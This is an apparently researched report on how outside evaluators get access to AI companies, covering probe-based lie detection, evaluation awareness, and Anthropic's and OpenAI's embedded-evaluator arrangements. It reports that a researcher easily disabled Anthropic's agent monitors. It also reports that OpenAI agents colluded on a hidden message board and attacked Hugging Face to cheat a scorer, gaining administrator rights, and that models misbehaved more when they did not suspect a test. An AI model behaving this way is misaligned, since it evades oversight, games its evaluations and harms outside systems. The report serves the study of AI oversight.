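| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

With 100 transcripts and the word probabilities, an evaluator's detector ranks about 27 in every 100 pairs the wrong way round. If the company supplies another 2,900 labelled transcripts, the errors fall to about 10. If it shows the evaluator one hidden layer instead, they fall to about 8, and if it does both, they fall to 2. Thirty times as much data therefore reduced errors slightly less than access to one layer did.

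Giving the probe access to one layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer raised it by 0.01 or less. A company and an evaluator who disagree over "full" white-box access may therefore be arguing mostly about layers that wouldn't improve this audit.

Computing power mattered little too. A probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did about as well as the best probes almost everywhere. Extracting the internal data from all the transcripts took under three hours of GPU time. For an audit like this one, computing expense is a poor reason to refuse access.

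How well extra transcripts made up for a lack of hidden-layer access varied by model. On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for 100 transcripts with one layer. On Gemma, both scored 0.93. On Qwen, 100 transcripts with one layer scored 0.98, compared with 0.88 for 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers. A rule that sets the necessary level of access by testing one company's model could easily be wrong for another's.

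The results also leave open whether more transcripts could have made up for the missing layer. By 3,000 transcripts, the probe's training data already included every statement in the pool, so the last additions were mostly repeats. A more varied collection might have helped more.

### New kinds of lie

The probes did far worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. For probes trained on all the layers and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new test, a user announced a harmful purpose and asked a multiple-choice question about weapons or hacking, and the model lied by picking an answer other than the one it normally gives. The fully trained probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 on this test, no better than guessing.

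More access sometimes lowered performance. On those multiple-choice lies, performance was best with word probabilities and fell modestly when the probe also used hidden layers. Training on 3,000 transcripts instead of 100 reduced the average score on new lies whenever the probe had access to a hidden layer. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes fitted the original lies too closely. The activations may also have reflected the instruction to deceive, which was in the model's input but not the probe's. If so, the probe partly learned to recognise a model following instructions, and a model that lies without being told to might have different activations. On Llama, the score fell least for a type of lie in which the system prompt can also tell the model to lie, which fits this explanation.

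The favourable exchange rates therefore apply only to lies for which the evaluator already has labelled examples. This is a serious restriction because evaluators worry most about deception that nobody has catalogued.

The audits were also simulations in which the researchers knew the right answers and had full access, so that they could measure what an evaluator with less access would miss. The fairness and substitution audits used tiny models with five inputs. The fairness figures come from the paper's contour charts, which show the best of 64 runs for each combination and so overstate how well the probes usually perform. The lie-detection scores above avoid this problem because they are averages over all the runs. Another method might do better with the same resources, so the scores are a lower bound on what an evaluator can achieve.

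Charnock and colleagues argued that different aspects of access do not appear to substitute for one another. The fairness audit is a clear counterexample to this as a general rule, because outputs were nearly sufficient. But the substitution audit supports Charnock and colleagues, and Goyal and colleagues did not test a backdoor, which was the example Charnock and colleagues gave. It seems most sensible to ask for each audit whether the outputs contain the evidence at all, because extra queries won't help if they don't.

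### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues argued before these measurements were made, in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), that access to outputs alone is not enough. Charnock and colleagues cite that paper to support the claim that black-box methods are unreliable at finding backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training).

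*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 auditing game in which teams looked for an objective that a model was concealing. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team with only API access did not. This is useful evidence because the auditors were people who had to work out what was wrong, instead of sorting answers into two known types. But it can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, since the successful team had both, and that team may simply have been better at auditing.

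The newest argument concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use and behave differently. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) presents the evidence. Apollo tests AI models for deception, so it would benefit from the access it asks for, but its examples deserve attention.

In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the chain of thought of the model o3. Removing passages in which the model speculated about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who only watched o3's normal behaviour would have underestimated how often it misbehaves when its reasoning doesn't mention a test. Ordinary black-box access does not allow this experiment, because the evaluator has to rewrite the model's reasoning partway through.

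An evaluator who reads the chain of thought without editing it may miss much of a model's evaluation awareness. In its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of this awareness in the written reasoning 0.8% of the time, and in the activations but not the written reasoning 6.5% of the time. The second figure is less certain because Anthropic's detector, like Goyal and colleagues' probes, may respond to something other than what it is meant to detect. When Anthropic suppressed the relevant activations in Mythos Preview and an earlier model, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. This is stronger evidence because the models' behaviour changed, although suppressing activations can have side effects.

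The probes Goyal and colleagues tested only read activations, while Apollo's main case rests on changing a model's reasoning or activations and observing the effects, as in the experiments on o3 and Mythos Preview. So the finding that one layer is nearly enough for catching familiar lies doesn't show that one layer is enough for investigating evaluation awareness.

Apollo asks for access to at least raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, and versions with fewer safety measures. It also proposes parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. This standard rises as the company's methods improve, without anyone having to revise the levels. But under parity alone, a company that never examines its own model's activations would not have to give outsiders access to them.

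### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reasons to be careful about how much access they give. An evaluator who can see word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design. A version without safety training could help a malicious employee of the evaluator plan a cyberattack, and a list of the filters' weaknesses would help anyone trying to get past them. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time, and the staff may have little experience of it.

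These dangers remain even if a company refuses all inside access, since people have used ordinary API access to extract training data and to copy a model's abilities. Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing the dangers with temporary accounts, records of everything an evaluator opens, and tools that run on the company's servers so that the weights never leave. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where "clean teams" read a rival's confidential files but take no part in decisions that could exploit them. They also propose preventing the company from watching the evaluator's tests, in case it trains the next model to pass them.

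Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is clearly feasible and unlikely to pose significant security risks. They may be too confident about fine-tuning, which can remove a model's refusals, but word probabilities seem a modest request. White-box access is harder to provide. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer chip where each side can use the other's material without seeing it. By January 2026 they had done so only with small systems not in commercial use. Apollo Research also favours isolated environments but leaves the details to researchers.

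The lie-detection experiment suggests a compromise for some audits that would reveal less of the model. For each reply, the probes received only an average of a hidden layer's activations, compressed from at least 5,120 numbers to 256, and they still reached 0.98. A company could do the averaging and compression on its own servers and give the evaluator only the 256 numbers, which should conceal the layer's size. The evaluator would then depend on the company to send the right numbers, as in the substitution audit, but could check by choosing a few replies at random and watching staff repeat the calculation on the company's premises.

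## Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator access

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the outside evaluator METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff have. METR is a non-profit that Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, started in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* It had already studied Anthropic several times with more limited access.

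### Four companies and one report

Early in 2026, METR ran a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any person's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, and gave METR non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust.

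METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve the public report, but each received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to comments. This arrangement gave METR more independence than some of its earlier agreements, which had required it to submit reports for approval.

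The companies still controlled much of the evidence. They could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the trial silently at any point before it approved the release of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked what METR found.

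METR said it accepted this because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It acknowledged that this dependence affected both the silent exit option and how hard it fought redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main findings. METR takes no payment from the companies, so it lacked the Gujarat auditors' motive for leniency, but its need to be invited back seems to have had a similar, milder effect.

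METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a separate project that gave an early idea of what an evaluator could do from inside Anthropic. A researcher spent weeks there testing the software that watches the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes.

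### The pledge to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In it he committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI later made a similar commitment. Six days after the essay, Anthropic published *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which explains that embedded evaluators work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to the people who make them. A conventional evaluator usually sees a nearly finished model and has to reconstruct the rest.

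Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The companies and the evaluators therefore had to negotiate. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI, fearing leaks of trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A later Reuters story, carried by CNA as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, cited a person familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October, METR published its own proposal, which asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its scheme the next day.

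### What each tier allows

Anthropic described the three tiers as still in development. CNA's account gives these terms:

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Who controls publication | Evaluators named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What it needs for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the report | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | The evaluator publishes without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public. | None |
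| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's own assessment of the dangers its models pose. It has already published a pilot review of the previous edition. Anthropic has good reason to read such a review before publication, since a careless paragraph could help someone make a weapon, but a right to remove dangerous details would address that risk. Its right to approve the whole review also lets it block conclusions that pose no such risk, such as "these safeguards are inadequate".

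Evaluators in the second tier have more freedom to publish than those in the first, but the third tier adds no more. No tier combines narrow access with free publication, even though an evaluator who has seen very little has few secrets to reveal. Anthropic might reply that a newcomer doesn't know which details are sensitive. That seems a good reason to check a newcomer's draft, but a weaker reason to have the power to block it.

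Anthropic also decides which evaluators move to a higher tier. It has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. SecureBio therefore has to criticise the work of a company that controls both whether it can publish the criticism and whether it gets more access. Like an auditor who wants to be rehired, it has an incentive to be lenient, though it may well be tough anyway. Written criteria for promotion would help, particularly if someone outside Anthropic applied them.

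The consulting firm Accenture's place in the scheme is less certain. Its AI business, Faculty, is to evaluate Anthropic's models, attack them to find weaknesses, and test their safeguards. In September Anthropic called this partnership an important step towards embedding evaluators. By October it was describing all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

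### METR's terms

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. This sharing could prove more useful than the system access. An outsider who has to request documents must know which ones exist, the problem Senator DeWine described with intelligence agencies, whereas someone who works in the same office may hear about a worrying result in conversation.

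Tying METR's access to an internal team's is much like Apollo Research's parity rule and has a similar weakness. If Anthropic stopped showing something to its risk-assessment teams, METR could lose access to it too.

Reports differ on METR's access to customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture (a model's internal design). CNA reports that these are off limits to METR, while UA.News says Anthropic may ask METR to remove them from a publication. The difference is important because an evaluator who has read a document can use it to reach a conclusion without publishing its contents.

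Access matters most for information about architecture. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR argued, partly from such information, that monitoring a model's written reasoning was likely to work. The companies' designs prevented their most capable models from carrying out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. If a future design removed that limit, a model could plan at length without leaving any text for a monitor to read. An evaluator without information about architecture might keep trusting the monitors after they had stopped being useful.

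Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may tell the public what kind of material was removed and whether it thinks the redaction was justified, without revealing the material. These terms are behind the claim in the headline of Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, that the company will not be able to silence its evaluators. The claim is fair for METR's conclusions, but the evidence METR can publish with them depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories.

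METR also works with Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic has reason to worry about what the six might pass on. METR (2026) describes a confidentiality policy with six levels, from public information to information restricted to a small group inside METR. The policy is mainly meant to prevent leaks through conversation and computer systems. It also limits what a disloyal employee could give away, since fewer people know each secret.

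### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. In both cases, outsiders have desks in the building, read internal documents and get to know the staff. But their legal positions are very different, for example in the United States.

| | Resident examiners at a large national bank | METR at Anthropic |
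|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator | METR supplies the people, but Anthropic chose METR |
| Who pays | Banks, through compulsory fees to the regulator | METR's donors |
| Right to information | The law lets examiners look into all the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath | Whatever Anthropic has agreed to provide |
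| After a bad finding | The regulator can fine the bank, order changes or remove managers | METR can publish |
| Who can send them away | The regulator. A bank can switch to a state charter, but then another regulator examines it. | Anthropic controls the building and the accounts |

Judged by who can dismiss whom, a bank examiner has power over the bank, while METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent. The bank also has to answer the examiner's questions even if they are on bad terms.

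A statute lets an American bank show its regulator confidential legal advice without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else. A company that shows such advice to a private non-profit such as METR probably gets no such protection, and could later have to hand the advice to people who are suing it. Anthropic may therefore have a sound reason for keeping privileged documents from METR, but a lawyer's memo about a serious incident could be among the most informative documents the company has. Legislation could remove this obstacle, which Anthropic can't do just by being willing to share.

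METR's right to publish gives it one advantage over a bank examiner. Bank regulators keep most examination findings secret, so the public has to trust them to act. But METR has no power to make Anthropic do anything, so publication is its only sanction. Bank regulators can impose fines and issue orders, so secrecy weakens them less than a redaction weakens METR.

### If Anthropic wants METR to leave

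Neither CNA nor UA.News reports an end date for METR's access, a notice period or the grounds on which Anthropic may withdraw it. Whatever the contract's terms, Anthropic could cut off that access within hours.

METR's main protection is the embarrassment Anthropic would face for throwing it out. Anthropic announced the arrangement publicly, and METR's right to report on the company's practices should include the right to report its own removal. Anthropic would therefore find it hard to end the arrangement silently, as happened with the spring trial. Embarrassment is a weaker deterrent when a company believes that the evaluator is about to publish something worse.

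A gradual reduction in access would be harder to spot. Anthropic could leave every account open while staff moved their franker conversations elsewhere, or while managers made important decisions in meetings that the risk-assessment teams don't attend. METR's proposal that evaluators should disclose limits on their access would help if METR notices the change and is willing to complain early.

### Too few evaluators, and the company picks them

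Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He argued that employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents, and that a team also designing its own tests will spend most of its time trying to keep up. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. Krell still preferred the arrangement to nothing and wanted the number of evaluators to grow with the models' capabilities.

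He is right that six people can't vouch for everything the company does, but they can still find serious problems, as the lone METR researcher did with Anthropic's monitors. A warning from the six would therefore deserve more weight than a clean report, since they might have missed problems in areas they hadn't examined. More staff could examine more areas, but Barnes has said that METR is struggling to hire enough researchers. John Strand, who owns another security company, was simply pleased, and hoped that every company building advanced models would do the same.

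Experts also told Reuters that they worry about independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. METR's record is the best evidence that it can remain independent. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised a staff survey Anthropic had relied on, partly for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. But METR's record is weak evidence about other evaluators, and Anthropic could still give the next place to a more lenient one if METR became too troublesome.

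METR is more financially independent of the companies it evaluates than most auditors are, though not completely. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story. It does accept access to models and free tokens (units of model use), which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

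Accenture is the more awkward case because Anthropic is paying it, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic's own standard for independence is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, and when it announced the deal it said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the people at Faculty who build an evaluation business around Anthropic may feel less secure. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, which gives it a reason to avoid alarming them.

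Anthropic argues in its defence that no better funding system exists yet and that somebody has to start. This is reasonable for a first year, but it will become less convincing if Anthropic is still paying when the five years are up.

### METR's reports since October

METR published three assessments of Anthropic in the three weeks after the announcement, all from work begun under other terms. The first was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect the terms of future reviews to be different.

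The other two appeared on 5 November and were a much harder test of what could be published. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's description, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the material included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and about 15 staff interviews. The agreed scope of the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a small number of cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

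METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

Readers can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say that its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. The six embedded evaluators may have the same problem, and their right to dispute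 a redaction in public is of little use if they can't explain what they are disputing.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could also show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. The second reason is serious because the trade secret and the hazard are largely the same information here, but it could justify hiding almost anything about how an AI company makes progress. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so outsiders had grounds to wonder which reason mattered more.

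McCandlish added that this work was separate from the embedded evaluators, so it can't show how Anthropic will behave under the third tier, where redactions are supposed to fit narrow categories. But it does suggest checking whether any of those categories covers compute and training information, which Anthropic's October announcement gives as examples of commercially sensitive material that it cannot share publicly. If one does, METR's next report on the speed of research could lose much the same evidence as this one did.

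METR still disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In the companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had also read the private version of the August risk report, which allowed it to find that the public version understated how much research was accelerating.

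The public has a conclusion from a credible evaluator but little way to test it. A second reader with the right to see all 100 pages could test it without publishing anything that would help a competitor. Thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. Anthropic could also agree in advance to let another evaluator or a government body read the unredacted version and state publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

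## OpenAI's investigations and embedded assessments

METR had worked inside OpenAI, on narrower terms, before Anthropic gave desks and accounts to six METR staff. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate an attack by its AI agents and, separately, try out a deeper review of its monitoring software. In November it signed agreements with four organisations for a first round of embedded assessments. The terms did not become steadily more generous. In one respect, the August investigators could publish more freely than an assessor who signed in November.

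### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

In July OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to break into software through a specified weakness. Each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

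Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, joined them under contract. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to spend two days on its premises. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days. In their second, they noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again. They published on 26 August, after six days on site. Reporting the gaps in their evidence evidently helped them get more access, at least from a company willing to cooperate.

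The agreement limited them to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, their attempts at concealment and their collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. This was a fair question, because the benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Its answer also seemed the most likely to suit OpenAI. The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate.

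The investigators could not send prompts to the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. OpenAI supplied the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought. The investigators spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers and used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

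Investigators who can only request data risk missing whatever the company leaves out. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of intrusion, so agents that used the message board without attacking anyone were probably under-represented. For the third visit, it provided 1,196 transcripts found by searching for use of the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. This check takes little effort, and other evaluators could copy it. However, it can't detect agents that communicated elsewhere, and in this case it relied on OpenAI for both the messages and the transcripts.

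### Which conclusions the limits weakened

The limits most hindered the team in explaining why the agents behaved as they did. One OpenAI researcher told the team that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they carried out each other's requests. This was a valuable lead, but pursuing it was out of scope.

With access to the research model, the team could have put it in a similar situation, changed one detail, such as whether its task was possible, and seen whether it still joined in. Without that access, their account of the agents' motives depended on what the agents had written at the time.

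The end date of 13 July caused a different problem. OpenAI collected the message-board data on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues had no transcripts from that later break-in. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board much, but couldn't rule it out. They also couldn't rule out that agents had rewritten the logs of their own work after 13 July, although they found no successful attempt before then.

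Readers also learned little about what the incident implied for OpenAI's products. OpenAI said it had never intended to release the research model, but a research model can still influence a product, for example by generating training data for it. The team had no mandate to investigate any such influence, and OpenAI redacted some of the report's details on how it had trained and used the model.

Because time was short and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the team delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. These agents invented differences between two sets of transcripts and tended to accept the attackers' view of what they were doing. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have caught any. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026),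 Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. More days on site would have allowed more checking by hand, although no team of three could have read everything.

These doubts concern the agents' motives and any undetected tampering. They do much less to undermine the finding that hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack, because the evidence for that is abundant.

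OpenAI let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work and could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. The investigators acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

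### The pilot review of July and August

While the Hugging Face investigation was under way, METR and Redwood Research were trying a closer form of access at OpenAI. Each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code and documentation, and to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities, and OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards.

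The pilot went further than the Hugging Face investigation in letting outsiders read the code, so they didn't have to guess which data to request. But the public learned less from it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. They told readers about this restriction and said they expected more transparency in future.

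According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the evaluators explained that the pilot was never meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public. That is a reasonable explanation for withholding details, but it is harder to see why evaluators shouldn't be allowed to say that something was redacted. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that OpenAI removed a paragraph, while a reader who doesn't know may think the summary is complete.

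The devices and escorts made it harder for evaluators to carry trade secrets to a competitor, but an escort may make conversations with staff less frank.

METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published. An access grant for this kind of work could include a return visit after the company reports fixing the problems, since the people who found a weakness are well placed to judge whether it is gone.

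### The four agreements of 16 November

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later the company announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It said the assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of the terms.

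In the table, reinforcement learning means training that rewards a model for good results, and a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, some unreleased; relevant code, training data and test results; records of changes made to training; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged; approved staff |
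| Goodfire | Analyse the models' internal workings in order to monitor training runs, debug them and improve alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. The two sides have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, of monitoring. | Checkpoints from that run, records of what the model did in training and in tests, and records from the monitors |
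| Transluce | Look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI uses in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Checking the third claim requires OpenAI's internal records, because outsiders cannot test what models did during past internal use.

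UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, named models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold material if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

That promise will be hard to enforce. Suppose Apollo asks for the rewards used in a training run, and those rewards encouraged deception. Because they are also a trade secret, OpenAI could withhold them to avoid embarrassment, which the promise forbids, while citing secrecy, which it permits. Someone outside both organisations would have to see the material to tell the difference.

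*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Mother Jones and NPR, 2026) mentions nobody in that role, no deadline for OpenAI's review of a draft, and no rule about an assessor's other business with the company. The contracts may contain such terms, but readers would need to know them to decide how far to trust an assessor's report. If a company has no deadline for redactions, it can delay a report until the model it covers is out of date.

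METR's assessment covers a narrower area than Apollo's, but METR has more freedom within it. OpenAI chose the training run and agreed on access and safety arrangements with METR, but METR will set its own priorities and choose which searches and experiments to run. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's published proposal for such assessments. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing this, since readers can compare the two.

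Goodfire is the hardest to describe as an outside monitor. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) but thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money is some evidence of its independence. But it would be useful to know whether OpenAI might make another offer, because a company that hopes to be bought has a reason to stay on good terms with the buyer.

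A group of evaluators proposed a stricter rule before these agreements. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Evaluators could still charge for the assessment itself, so the rule would address only part of the problem that the Gujarat experiment examined.

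### From a conversation to a published finding

An invented example illustrates Apollo's rules on conversations with staff. An engineer at OpenAI wants to tell an Apollo assessor that one training run rewarded agents for carrying out other agents' requests, even when the requests were unrelated to their own task. If true, this bears directly on Apollo's first claim, which is about incentives in training.

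The engineer can talk to Apollo if OpenAI has already put them on its list of approved contacts. Apollo can suggest people for the list, but OpenAI chooses them. NPR reports that if an engineer who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI therefore learns that the engineer wants to talk before Apollo learns what about. That hardly matters if the engineer only wants to correct a file name, but it might silence someone who believes a manager has hidden a problem.

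If OpenAI agrees to the conversation, Apollo will know about the rewards and can use that information to decide where to look next. Before publishing it, Apollo needs either independent proof or an attestation, which is a formal statement by OpenAI that the fact is true. Apollo would ask for the attestation and meanwhile search the reward records. That search may fail if the run is outside the agreed models or dates, or if OpenAI withholds the records for one of the permitted reasons.

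| Result | What Apollo can publish |
|---|---|
| OpenAI attests to the fact | The fact, with OpenAI's word behind it |
| OpenAI declines, but Apollo finds proof in the records | The fact, as Apollo's own finding |
| OpenAI declines, and Apollo finds no proof | That OpenAI declined an attestation, and how this limits Apollo's conclusions |

OpenAI may then ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. For example, the conclusion might appear without the reward figures that prove it. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

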